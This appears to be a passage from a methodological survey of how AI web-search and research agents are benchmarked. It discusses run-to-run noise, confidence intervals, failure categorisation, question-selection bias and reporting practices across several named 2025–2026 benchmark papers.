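A test that uses a frozen copy of the web cannot include questions that need current information. For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang and colleagues surveyed users and found that a large share of their questions were of this kind, so the benchmark treats being up to date as part of the task. One query asks for a history of artistic styles "up to the present", followed by a placeholder that the evaluator replaces with the date of the test. Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed questions go stale or leak into the training data of later models. Leaked questions help a model less when the right answers keep changing, because the answers it memorised go out of date.

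The drawback is that evaluators have no fixed answer to grade against. Part of the score comes from checklists written in advance. For a query about the size of the American market for business AI services, one item requires figures for 2024 and 2025. That item can be applied on any date, but a report can satisfy it with the wrong figures, so the evaluator has to check the citations separately, and the cited pages may have changed. *EverydayBench*, by Huang and colleagues, similarly fixes the conditions that an acceptable result must meet and leaves the result itself open. This allows it to test current tasks, but stored outputs lose points as they age.

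Frozen and live tests suit different uses. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method or harness improves search should freeze as much as possible, since drift could hide a gain of two or three points. The result then gives little evidence of how the system handles blocked pages, breaking news or an index with billions of documents. A buyer choosing between products this month needs live results, preferably from all the products on the same days, even though nobody can reproduce them later. Evaluators can't freeze the search results for a product that people can only use through its own website with its own search engine.

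A series of snapshots would avoid part of this trade-off. LongEval's six monthly collections are each fixed, so anyone can repeat a test on them, and comparing results across them shows how much scores and rankings change. Running a few open deep-search agents several times on each snapshot in such a series would separate differences between snapshots from differences between runs. This would require storing a large share of the web every month, and either writing questions whose answers stay correct or keeping a separate answer key for each date.

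## What single runs can show about failures

Each run produces a score and a trajectory, which is the record of every query, search result and opened page. Readers can often use the trajectory to find where a wrong answer came from. Researchers therefore use single-run studies to describe how systems fail, even when the studies are too small to rank those systems. How well this works depends on what they claim about the failures.

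### From one case to a cause

Suppose system B searched for the footbridge, got the right local-history page in its results, never opened it and answered 1891. This one trajectory proves that B can fail to open a relevant page its search has returned. A later success wouldn't change that, so a second run is unnecessary. To verify the case, someone only has to check that the record is complete and that both the page and the answer key give the right year.

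The claim that B often overlooks pages is about a rate, so it needs a count and an interval. If 21 of B's 100 attempts failed this way, the Wilson interval is about 14% to 30%.

Seeing no cases of an error also doesn't show that the system never makes it. If the error has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Zero cases in 100 attempts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, or about 38 failures on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

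A claim that B overlooks pages more often than another system requires comparing the two on the same questions, with the same labelling rules and the right denominator. Suppose a stronger system, C, fails 20 of the 100 questions and overlooks the page in 10 of those failures. Overlooked pages account for 50% of C's failures and 30% of B's (21 of 70), but B overlooked the page on about twice as many questions (21 versus 10).

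The trajectory can't establish that B failed because it didn't open the page, since B might have misread the page even if it had opened it. To find out, a researcher has to go back to that step, make B open the page and see whether it then answers correctly.

### How researchers label failures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EMBERS*, collected 1,932 trajectories from three search systems (DeepDiver, WebSailor and WebExplorer) on three benchmarks, exactly the number that one attempt by each system at each of the 644 questions would produce. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers drew 384 wrong ones at random to read. This is a conventional sample size, for which the 95% interval around any share extends at most five percentage points to each side.

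Two researchers assigned each failure to the stage where the system made its first uncorrected error. If a system misread "former schoolteacher" and then searched competently for the wrong bridge, the failure would count as a misunderstood question, not a bad search. The researchers read the same 100 trajectories independently, compared their judgments and agreed on a set of categories. They then divided the other 284 between them. The category counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

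| Stage | Error | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming subquestions | Misread ambiguous wording | 72 | 18.8% |
| | Dropped a necessary detail | 71 | 18.5% |
| | Overlooked a clue in the question | 67 | 17.4% |
| | Could not identify something from an indirect description | 42 | 10.9% |
| Searching | Could not read a relevant page | 43 | 11.2% |
| | Worded the query badly | 22 | 5.7% |
| | Followed a popular related topic | 18 | 4.7% |
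| | Mistranslated a name or term | 10 | 2.6% |
| Final reasoning | Found the facts but failed at simple counting, ordering or arithmetic | 39 | 10.2% |

In one of the reasoning failures, a system had to add the years of John Lennon's birth and death but added their digits instead.

The first stage accounts for 252 of the 384 failures, or 65.6%, with an interval of about 61% to 70%. For these systems and benchmarks, well over half of the failures probably began with how the system interpreted the question. The shares for the finer categories are less certain. The interval for translation errors runs from 1.4% to 4.7%, and the three largest categories differ by only a few cases, so their order is not meaningful.

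These intervals allow for the choice of trajectories but not for labelling errors. Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned the three stages at random, in the proportions above, would agree half the time. If two people agreed on 80% of the trajectories, kappa would therefore be only 0.6. The kappa of 0.83 in *EMBERS* comes from a different task, in which two people judged altered test questions and the grading of the answers. It doesn't measure how reliably the researchers assigned failures to these categories, and for most of the sample only one person assigned them.

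The labelling rule also favours early stages, because when a system misreads the question and later makes an arithmetic mistake, only the misreading is counted. Li and colleagues rightly warn that a stage's share of the failures is not the probability that the stage fails. Up to three failures in the sample may also come from the same question, one per system, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

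### Failures before and after the target appears

A program can label some failures without human judgment. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, each of 540 questions described a paper that agents had to identify. After each run, a program checked whether the paper had appeared in the search results and whether the agent had tried to look inside it. One set of instructions was to search with the question verbatim, and another was to use short keyword queries.

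| Outcome | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 (17.8%) | 133 (24.6%) |
| Wrong, target never appeared | 333 (61.7%) | 64 (11.9%) |
| Wrong, target appeared but agent never looked inside | 67 (12.4%) | 277 (51.3%) |
| Wrong, agent tried to look inside the target | 44 (8.1%) | 66 (12.2%) |

With keywords, failures in which the target never appeared fell from 62% to 12% of all questions, but accuracy rose by only 6.85 points (interval 2.59 to 11.11). Most of the failures had moved to a later stage. Of the 333 questions on which the target never appeared without keywords, the agent answered 64 correctly with them. On another 182, the target appeared with keywords but the agent ignored it.

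With keywords, 281 questions left the "never appeared" category and only 12 entered it. Run noise alone would have moved similar numbers in both directions, so it can't plausibly explain this change in the failure pattern. One run per condition is enough to establish a difference this large between the two sets of runs.

A single run isn't enough to establish that the keywords caused a failure. The paper calls its findings descriptive partly because the records don't confirm that every condition used the same model and settings. The researchers also built the document collection to include the target papers, so a target might go unseen much more often in other collections.

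They also ran each condition only once, which matters more for the smaller differences. A third set of instructions made the agent look inside a candidate paper before it searched again or answered. It got 133 answers right, the same number as plain keyword search, but 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong, together 22% of the questions. Two other search strategies differed from keyword search on 119 and 117 questions. Run noise could account for many of these differences, since 9% to 19% of marks changed between identical attempts in Mustahsan and colleagues' experiments. A second run of plain keyword search would have shown how many of the 120 changes to expect from run noise alone.

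### Questions that every system failed

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 very hard questions in 13 languages, and many of the questions depend on videos, scanned documents or maps. Two Gemini and three GPT-5.6 models each attempted every question once, using their own provider's search tool. The best model scored 31.7%. On 244 questions (57.7%), no model has a recorded correct answer, although two of these questions include an unresolved outcome. Another 49 questions were each solved by exactly one model.

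Failure by all five models is stronger evidence that a question is hard than failure by one. If each model had a 50% chance of answering correctly and their results were independent, all five would fail only 3% of the time. If each had a 25% chance, all five would fail 24% of the time, so the models may still be able to answer questions that all five failed.

The number of questions that all five models failed is more informative than any single question. If failures were unrelated across models, we would expect about 130 such questions from the five accuracy scores. The actual number is nearly twice that, so the models tend to fail the same questions.

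The reason could lie in the search tools, though, because the five models use only two of them. The three GPT models share their provider's tool, and the two Gemini models share theirs. If neither search index contains the necessary page, all five models fail. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 81 questions correctly with its provider's search and 113 with Exa, another search service. Aji and colleagues left the Exa runs out of their count, so Sol may have solved some of the 244 with Exa. Shared failure is most convincing when the systems use different models, search tools and harnesses, and someone else has shown that the answer can be found.

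Without that last condition, a question that every system fails may itself be faulty. Suppose 2% of the answer keys were wrong, or about eight of the 423. Nearly all eight would be among the questions that every system failed, because a correct answer to any of them would be marked wrong. Five different wrong answers suggest that a question is hard, while the same "wrong" answer from several systems is a good reason to recheck the key.

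To guard against this, Aji and colleagues had a second person check that each answer was correct and unique and that the evidence was accessible. They also gave 30 of the questions to native speakers of Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, who could search the web but not use AI. The participants answered 15 correctly and took a median of 55 minutes per question, including the four they gave up on. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13 of the same 30 correctly, including only eight that the participants had solved, so at least seven of its failures were on questions that a person could answer. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many of the 244 questions are sound. A more direct check would be to give models the evidence, as Chen and colleagues did for BrowseComp-Plus, and examine any questions they still failed.

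The benchmark results also give some hints about what the hard questions have in common. All five models failed 35 of the 47 questions (74%) whose English translation contains the word "video". But "video" was near the top of a ranking of 264 words, so its failure rate is probably exaggerated for the same reason that a top-ranked model's score is. Aji and colleagues present these associations as descriptive, not causal.

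### Testing which step caused a failure

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested steps blamed for failures by changing them. Its agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. After a failure, another model read the trajectory and proposed a replacement action for one step. The software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. It repeated this five times, and did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The difference between the two success rates measures the effect of the correction.

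The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the software replayed the original action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without the comparison, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to cause these recoveries.

In one case, an agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote the email. Seven of these corrections succeeded in all five continuations and the other two succeeded in four, while the placebo succeeded in one of five. Two other models changed a step nine steps before the email, making the agent look up an order. This worked in three of five continuations, while the placebo worked in none. Five continuations are too few to be sure about either step, but both may have mattered. A successful correction shows that changing a step can prevent the failure, not that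 the step was the only cause or the first one.

This test is difficult on the live web, where nobody can restore the exact state of an earlier search. For browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* (2026) instead has a language model predict whether a corrected run would have succeeded, which is weaker evidence than carrying out that run. A frozen corpus would make the actual test possible.

Li and colleagues did intervene in live searches, but they started with questions that a system had answered correctly three times in a row. They altered the question or one of the system's search queries, then ran the system again. It failed 66% of the time when they made contextual details less explicit, and 21% of the time when they added irrelevant words. This supports the idea that unclear context causes failures. The size of the effect is less certain, because they ran each altered version only once and did not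 rerun the original for comparison. In a human check of a sample covering all types of alteration, about 11% had also lost information needed for the answer.

A pattern that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, found at least one wrong turn or pointless loop in 663 of 1,294 successful runs (51%). Anyone who read only the failed runs could easily blame a failure on a wrong turn that usually does no harm.

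### Failures that disappear on a rerun

The main objection to single-run failure studies is that one failed run cannot show whether the system always fails the question or fails it half the time. This applies to *EMBERS* and to the failure categories in *K-BrowseComp*, since both are based on one attempt per question.

Suppose system B always fails 50 of its 100 questions, always answers ten correctly and has an even chance on the other 40. In an average run it fails 70 questions, 20 of which it could just as easily have answered correctly. Suppose also that it fails 35 of the 50 questions by misreading them and the other 15 by overlooking a page, while all its failures on the 40 uncertain questions come from overlooking a page. An average run then contains 35 failures of each kind. A developer would conclude that the two problems are equally serious, but misreading causes 70% of the failures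 on questions that B always fails.

Failures often disappear when a task is retried. Canale and Soulis retried 124 failed tasks twice each, and the agents failed at least one retry on only 78. On 62 of those 78, half of the original 124, the agent also failed at least four of five restarts from partway through the run. Better agents may have even fewer repeatable failures. A stronger agent passed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt. It failed at least one of two retries after only three of its failures in 210 attempts, and in none of those cases did it also fail at least four of five restarts. A stable overall pass rate can hide changes on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 computer tasks in each of two runs, but its result differed between the runs on 17.3% of the tasks. Podivilov and colleagues' agent had mixed results on half of its tasks.

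Some kinds of failure recur across runs more than others. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) ran twelve agents three times on exams that involved analysing data and reasoning about causes. Errors in data analysis recurred most, while tool failures rarely recurred. A single run can't show whether a tool breaks on certain questions or occasionally on any of them, and the two problems would need quite different remedies.

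The objection is right about individual questions but weaker for broad categories. In 95% of B's runs, between 14 and 26 of the 40 borderline questions would fail, so the share of overlooked pages would stay between about 45% and 54%. About 20 questions would be marked differently between two runs, but the overall mix would change little.

If the failures come from unrelated questions, the ordinary interval around a category's share already includes run noise, just as the interval around a single-run score does. Li and colleagues' interval of 61% to 70% therefore doesn't need widening merely because each system ran once. The share describes the mix of failures in a typical run, including unlucky failures on questions the system can sometimes answer. Only repeated attempts can separate these from failures on questions it can never answer.

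An evaluator can get much of that information by rerunning only the failed questions. If B attempted its 70 failed questions twice more, it would fail about 55 of them both times, including 50 that it always fails. The number of steps this saves depends on the system's accuracy. In *EMBERS*, failed attempts averaged 19.9 steps and successful ones 15.2. At those lengths, rerunning B's failures once would take about three quarters as many steps as rerunning every question. For a system with 83% accuracy, it would take about a fifth as many.

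Rerunning a question shows whether a failure repeats on that question, but not whether the agent would fail in the same way on others. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests for the broader weakness by building new tasks that differ in their details but could trigger the same error. It attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour only if a large enough share of the new tasks reproduce it.

Rerunning only the failures also misses lucky successes. Of B's 30 correct answers, 20 would be on borderline questions, and none of these would be rerun, so any weakness that didn't show in the first run would stay hidden. Counting a question as correct if B solved it on one retry would also inflate the score, from 30% to about 40%, because only the failures would get a second chance. Rerunning a random sample of the successes would help with both problems. If 15 of B's 30 were rerun, about five would fail,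 enough to show that many of its correct answers had depended on luck.

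## When a single-run table should be read as description only

The K-BrowseComp results table is worth working through in full because Lee and colleagues also published the counts behind its scores, a small test with a different search provider, and an account of how the models failed. They ran eleven models once on the same 300 Korean questions, using Perplexity Search with at most ten searches per question. Kanana-2 has no score because it sent too many malformed search requests. The 95% Wilson intervals below are calculated from the counts for the other ten models.

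| Model | Correct answers | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 137 | 45.7% | 40–51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 30.7% | 26–36% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92 | 30.7% | 26–36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90 | 30.0% | 25–35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70 | 23.3% | 19–28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36 | 12.0% | 9–16% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 34 | 11.3% | 8–15% |
| K-EXAONE | 31 | 10.3% | 7–14% |
| A.X-4.0 | 16 | 5.3% | 3–8% |
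| HyperCLOVAX | 7 | 2.3% | 1–5% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first in this setup, and its lead over every other model is significant under an unpaired test with Bonferroni correction. The same test finds a significant difference in 32 of the 45 pairs of models. The models fall into three groups: GPT-5.5 alone, the four from GPT-5.4-mini to Gemma, and the five from Qwen down. Each model is significantly ahead of every model in a lower group.

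The order inside a group is much less certain. In experiments by Mustahsan and colleagues, two attempts at the same question got different marks 9% to 19% of the time. At a rate of 15%, the difference between two models' totals on 300 questions would have a standard deviation of about seven answers from run noise alone. Even if GLM-5.1 averaged two more correct answers than DeepSeek-V4-Pro over many runs of these questions, DeepSeek would finish ahead in about 38% of reruns.

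The mix of subjects can also affect the ranking. Of the three models that scored around 30%, GPT-5.4-mini did best on entertainment and media (43 of 109 questions), DeepSeek on education (11 of 35) and GLM on sports and games (11 of 26). These differences may be luck, but a benchmark with fewer entertainment questions could easily put any of the three in second place. Intervals for single subjects are even wider. GPT-5.5 answered seven of the ten questions on history, culture and politics, which gives an interval of 40% to 89%.

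Gemma probably performs worse than the three models above it, but the evidence is weak. Its unpaired comparison with GPT-5.4-mini gives p = 0.04. If the two models' marks had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would give about p = 0.004, which is still above the corrected threshold of 0.0011.

### One change of search provider

Lee and colleagues also ran two of the models on a fixed sample of 100 questions under three search settings. The sample had 80 questions from the main set and 20 from a second set that a language model wrote.

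| Model | Perplexity, 10 searches | Perplexity, 20 searches | Exa, 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 29 | 28 | 17 |
| K-EXAONE | 12 | 16 | 15 |

With Perplexity and ten searches, Gemma leads by 17 points (unpaired interval 6 to 28). With Exa, it leads by 2 points (interval −8 to +12).

The paper concludes that the amount of searching and the choice of backend are each "a weak predictor of success", and that a model's ability to keep track of candidates and clues across its searches is a stronger signal. The results don't support the conclusion about the backend. When the backend changed, Gemma's correct answers fell by 12, from 29 to 17, a larger difference than the seven points between Gemma and GPT-5.4-mini in the main table. The average change over the two models is only −4.5 points because K-EXAONE improved while Gemma got worse. The paper also doesn't measure how well each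 model kept track of its clues, so this effect can't be compared with that of the backend.

The results also don't establish that the backend matters a great deal. The interval around the 15-point change in Gemma's lead runs from about 0 to 30 points. Gemma's 29 correct answers may also reflect a lucky run, since its scores on the two full sets of questions, 23.3% and 17%, would predict about 22 in this sample. If luck produced part of the difference, Gemma would probably have scored lower on a second run with Perplexity as well. One more run of the original setting would have helped to separate the effect of the backend from luck.

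The reading is better supported for the amount of searching, since doubling the limit changed the scores by only −1 and +4 points. But Gemma averaged 8.1 searches on its wrong answers in the main run, so the limit of ten may not have restricted it much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.8, so at least 80% of its wrong attempts must have used all ten searches, yet the 20-search test did not include it. According to the paper, the search counts don't show that ten searches are enough.

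GPT-5.5 still ranks first with Perplexity, but the claim is limited to that setup. Its lead is 15 points, and one change of provider moved the gap between two other models by the same amount. GPT-5.5 may well lead with Exa too, but nobody has tested that combination.

### Failure categories and filtered questions

Lee and colleagues defined nine categories of failure from reading the trajectories. One covers attempts that never produce a valid answer. The others are a poor opening search, evidence hidden by awkward page structures, failure to connect sources, misread tables and lists, choosing the wrong search result, confusion over rare names, losing track of the question's conditions, and mistakes in steps such as counting or date arithmetic.

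One question asked for a K-pop group that met conditions about a competition before its debut, its members' nationalities and its albums. The model searched for each clue separately and never checked one list of groups against all of them. It answered "Winner", which didn't meet the album condition. The correct answer was Ladies' Code. The search counts also accurately describe these runs. A.X-4.0 averaged only 1.4 searches on its wrong answers, so it usually stopped searching early.

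The paper's claims about how common each failure is are harder to use. It calls four of the failure categories dominant once a model has found relevant evidence, but the category counts in its main text cover only the second, synthetic set of questions. Of those 100 questions, 59 are labeled for misread tables and lists, and 21 for losing track of conditions. The generator, Claude Code, aimed each draft at a chosen kind of failure and revised it up to four times, so the counts partly reflect which traps it could build reliably.

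A draft question passed only if its answer did not appear directly in search results, a model given the source page could find the answer, and both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed the question when they could only search. Of 268 candidates, 100 passed.

Keeping only the questions that both models failed selects for bad luck as well as difficulty. If each model had an independent 50% chance of answering a question, both would fail it a quarter of the time, and it would enter the benchmark as a question that neither could answer. GPT-5.4-mini has no score on this set because the selection rule would make it zero.

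The filter may also affect related models. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by almost 16 points on the human-written questions but by only 4 on the synthetic ones, where GPT-5.5 scored 26%. Perhaps GPT-5.5 tends to fail the same questions as the smaller related model. But the subjects also differ, since science and technology make up 7% of the human-written questions and 33% of the synthetic ones, and the interval for a four-point gap on 100 questions easily includes zero. People found the synthetic set easier. Korean speakers with 30 minutes per question and no AI tools answered 8 of 30 synthetic questions and 1 of 30 human-written ones, while GPT-5.5 answered 11 and 15 of the same questions, respectively.

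Lee and colleagues rightly report the synthetic scores separately and describe the set as a stress test. They also state the main limits of their benchmark, which are its modest size, its uneven subject coverage, its use of a single harness, provider, search limit and run, and its reliance on web pages and rankings that change over time. The human-written questions may have a milder form of the selection problem, because contributors could test their drafts on models with web access to check the difficulty.

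### Conditions for a descriptive reading

The same problems occur in many other tables. If any of the following conditions applies, the affected part of the table describes the recorded runs and supports few conclusions beyond them.

| Condition | Evidence that would lift it |
|---|---|
| The gap between two systems lies within its interval | More questions, or a paired test on the marks for each question |
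| There are few questions | New questions of the same kind |
| The systems used one search backend on one date | The same systems with another backend and on another date |
| Nobody recorded the versions | A dated record of the model, harness, search tool and grader |
| The writers kept questions because models failed them | Scores on unfiltered questions, or a filter that uses models unrelated to those in the table |
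| Someone chose the reported run after seeing the results | The scores of all runs, or a rule fixed in advance |

Each condition limits only some claims. Using one backend doesn't weaken the claim that GPT-5.5 did best with that backend, and a gap within its interval doesn't cast doubt on the larger gaps in the same table.

Very small samples can mislead even the people who collected them. *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a 2026 paper on training agents, reports that two of its own claims went too far and presents them as a case for replication. The most distinctive one failed when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also stopped treating two earlier results of 0 out of 5 as true zeros. The Wilson interval for such a result extends to 43%.

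Choosing which run to report after seeing the scores can add several points. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-calling tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With this variation, the best of three runs would be about 4.6 points above the mean on average, and the best of five about 6.3 points above it. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many runs there were.

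The variation is also suspiciously large, since the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points if the marks on different tasks varied independently. The excess could be chance, but the grader is another plausible cause because it writes new criteria each time it grades a task.

Missing version records can make two scores impossible to compare. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. The two evaluations had used different harnesses, and someone had since relabelled the official one. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

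They then rated twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or a fixed identifier for the exact software environment, and run dates were usually missing. The extra category for harnesses raises the agent average from 0.36 to 0.38, although they suggest it lowers it. One person rated each paper once, the sample is small, and the papers introduce benchmarks rather than report the latest results on them, so the averages are a rough indication at best. However, readers can easily check which details are missing.

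Readers also rarely see how many runs failed. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reports, alongside the main score, how many runs failed, crashed or were skipped. An agent that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and crashes on 20 scores 30% if the crashes count as failures and 37.5% if the software drops them. K-BrowseComp is more open here, since it lists Kanana-2 with a dash and explains why.

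Masters and colleagues also regraded saved outputs under different rules, and scores changed by up to 20.9 points. The largest change was on MLE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, where the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of a pass. The drop reflects the change in definition more than an error in either score, but a reader who sees only "34.2%" can't tell which definition was used.

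### How researchers disclose these limits

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, tested AGINT, a harness that makes software agents build up a checked record of evidence. They ran AGINT three times in each setting but ran the two comparison methods only once, because time and budget were limited. They therefore treat their tables as "descriptive rankings" and do not claim statistical separation.

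Calling the results a descriptive ranking is too modest for some of them. On the task of deciding whether 128 software patches would pass their tests, AGINT with the model GLM-5 scored 0.543 on a measure of how well it rejected bad patches, with a spread of 0.068 across its runs. The plain agent scored 0.256. If the plain agent's score varied as much, the gap would be nearly four standard deviations, so it would very probably reappear on the same patches. With the strongest model, the margins were small and the paper claims no effect. The paper's wording also varies. One summary of the results uses the phrase "improves both tasks below the model ceiling", which is a broader claim than a descriptive ranking, and a reader who stops there will miss the caveat.

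In *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), twelve agents each answered eight questions about a simulated company three times. The best agent got 18 of its 24 attempts right. Gruenbaum and colleagues write that the intervals are up to 37 points wide, that most differences between agents lack statistical support, and that all the results come from one generated company. On another set of 27 questions, which each model answered once, the four strongest models got between 22 and 25 right. Gruenbaum and colleagues call this "little evidence for ranking" them.

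Even the wide published intervals can be too narrow, because they treat the 24 attempts on eight questions as independent. The best agent was right every time on six questions and wrong every time on the other two. As evidence of how it would do on new questions, its result is therefore closer to 6 out of 8 than to 18 out of 24. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 8 is 41% to 93%, wider than the published 55% to 88%.

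The paper also gives two different totals for the two hardest questions: 1 success in 84 attempts in the abstract, and 1 in 72 in the discussion of the results. Twelve agents making three attempts at each of two questions would make 72 attempts. The saved files record whether each attempt was correct but not what the agent answered, so nobody can study the wrong answers.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 107 planning and scheduling tasks in *ORAgentBench*. Most rows in their main table come from one run, and a note identifies the one row that averages three. They also tested an agent with no written guidance, with general guidance and with expert guidance, and call the result "descriptive evidence" because each version ran once. In the paper's other single-run results, pass rates on the easy tasks correspond to whole numbers out of 32, but the 59.81% for expert guidance would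 mean 19.14 tasks. Counts or per-task marks would let a reader find the mistake.

An error bar is useful only if readers know what kind of variation it covers. A conference checklist reproduced in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) includes this among the things researchers should state. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on organising knowledge about fruit-fly genes, does this well. Its intervals come from resampling the genes, and it warns that they don't cover repeated runs. It describes small differences between models as patterns in the estimates and reserves firmer language for large gaps. *MagTrace* (2026), which tests an agent that searches the literature on magnetic materials, resamples its 18 materials for overall results and the six repeats for results on a single material. One of its match rates is 65%, with an interval from 41% to 87%.

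Some researchers publish no interval and say so. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist's question about error bars and describes itself as a compact diagnostic study that claims no statistical superiority. That is acceptable for a study of how models fail, though intervals would have been easy to add.

It is hard to say how common good disclosure is. Bjarnason and colleagues write that most papers on agents report a score from one run per task. Mustahsan and colleagues say that many benchmarks report single-run scores without intervals, and that some papers that average three runs also omit them. *FlyAOC* names five influential benchmarks that reported scores without formal intervals or significance tests (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) and an exception, BrowserGym, which reports uncertainty. These statements agree, but none comes from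 a count over a systematic sample of papers, so they can't establish what share of the field reports repeats or intervals.

### Cheaper ways to learn more

Cost is the usual defence of single runs, and often a fair one, but several of the conditions above need little or no extra computing.

Confidence intervals can be computed without extra runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses only part of each benchmark because running everything would cost too much. It computes intervals by resampling its existing pass or fail marks 10,000 times for each model and benchmark. The intervals typically extend 1 to 14 points to each side. The paper calls its conclusions robust on this basis, but 14 points to each side is wide enough to cover most gaps between neighbouring models.

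New questions cost less to write than one might expect. Lee and colleagues paid outside contributors about $60 to $70 for every 10 to 15 questions, or roughly $4 to $7 each, not counting the researchers' own time for checking them. Each question can then be used to test ten models. Suppose a question costs $7 to write and, for illustration, each attempt costs $1. Running the question once on all ten models then costs $10. Under the formula from Zhou and colleagues given earlier, one attempt per model is about the best choice at these prices, even when run noise is high.

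Repeating a small random subset of questions is enough to estimate how much results vary between runs. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), a study of models rather than agents, repeated 100 items ten times for each of two tasks before its main experiment. Agreement between runs was high, with an average kappa of 0.885 on one task and 0.760 on the other, and the researchers then ran the full study once. They also note that taking the majority answer hardly improved accuracy, but this is a weaker argument for single runs because voting can fail to help even when individual answers vary.

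*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran each of several models three times on each of 40 artificial data sets. For three of the models, two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. Run noise made up 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision, respectively.

The same check on K-BrowseComp could be small. Suppose an evaluator reran 60 random questions once, which adds 20% to the cost, and nine marks changed. The estimated rate of changed marks would be 15%, with a wide interval from 8% to 26%. But the standard deviation of a model's score on all 300 questions depends on the square root of that rate, so it would lie between about 1.2 and 2.1 points. This range is narrow enough to show that run noise can't explain GPT-5.5's 15-point lead but can easily explain the order of the next three models.

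Some benchmarks have too few tasks for this approach, and no more to add. In the experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained only 39.4% of the variance in scores when failed runs counted. This share is the reliability of a single run. If R is that reliability, the average of k runs has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Three runs would raise it from 39% to 66%, and five to about 76%. Here repeats are worth their price.

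Evaluators can also vary the search provider without extra attempts. For K-BrowseComp, they could randomly assign half of the 300 questions to Perplexity and half to Exa, with every model using the same provider on a given question. Each model's score would then average over the two providers. The change in the gap between Gemma and K-EXAONE from one provider to the other would have a standard error of about 6 points, small enough to give a fair chance of detecting a 15-point change. Interleaving the models' runs, as suggested earlier, also requires no extra attempts.

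Evaluators can also run fewer tasks by stopping early on comparisons that are already clear. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results from several agent benchmarks as if only some of the tasks had run. A partial run was enough if it contradicted the full result in at most 5% of cases in either direction, covered the main groups of tasks, and left no more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

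The high figure for SWE-bench Verified is less discouraging than it looks because Huang's target is the order in the completed table, where a single task can decide which of two systems ranks higher. That order may change in a rerun, so it is often correct to leave a close comparison undecided. Clear comparisons need far fewer questions. On 50 random K-BrowseComp questions, GPT-5.5's expected lead over K-EXAONE would already be more than four standard errors. The evaluator should still fix the stopping rule in advance, because checking after every question and stopping at the first significant gap produces false differences.

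The easiest step is to keep and publish the records. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) lists what someone needs to reproduce a score: the version of the model service, the sampling settings, the rules for retries, the code that reads the answers, the grader and the raw outputs. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds a trace of every tool call and its result. For a search benchmark, adding the date, provider and answer to the file of per-question marks described earlier would cover most of this.
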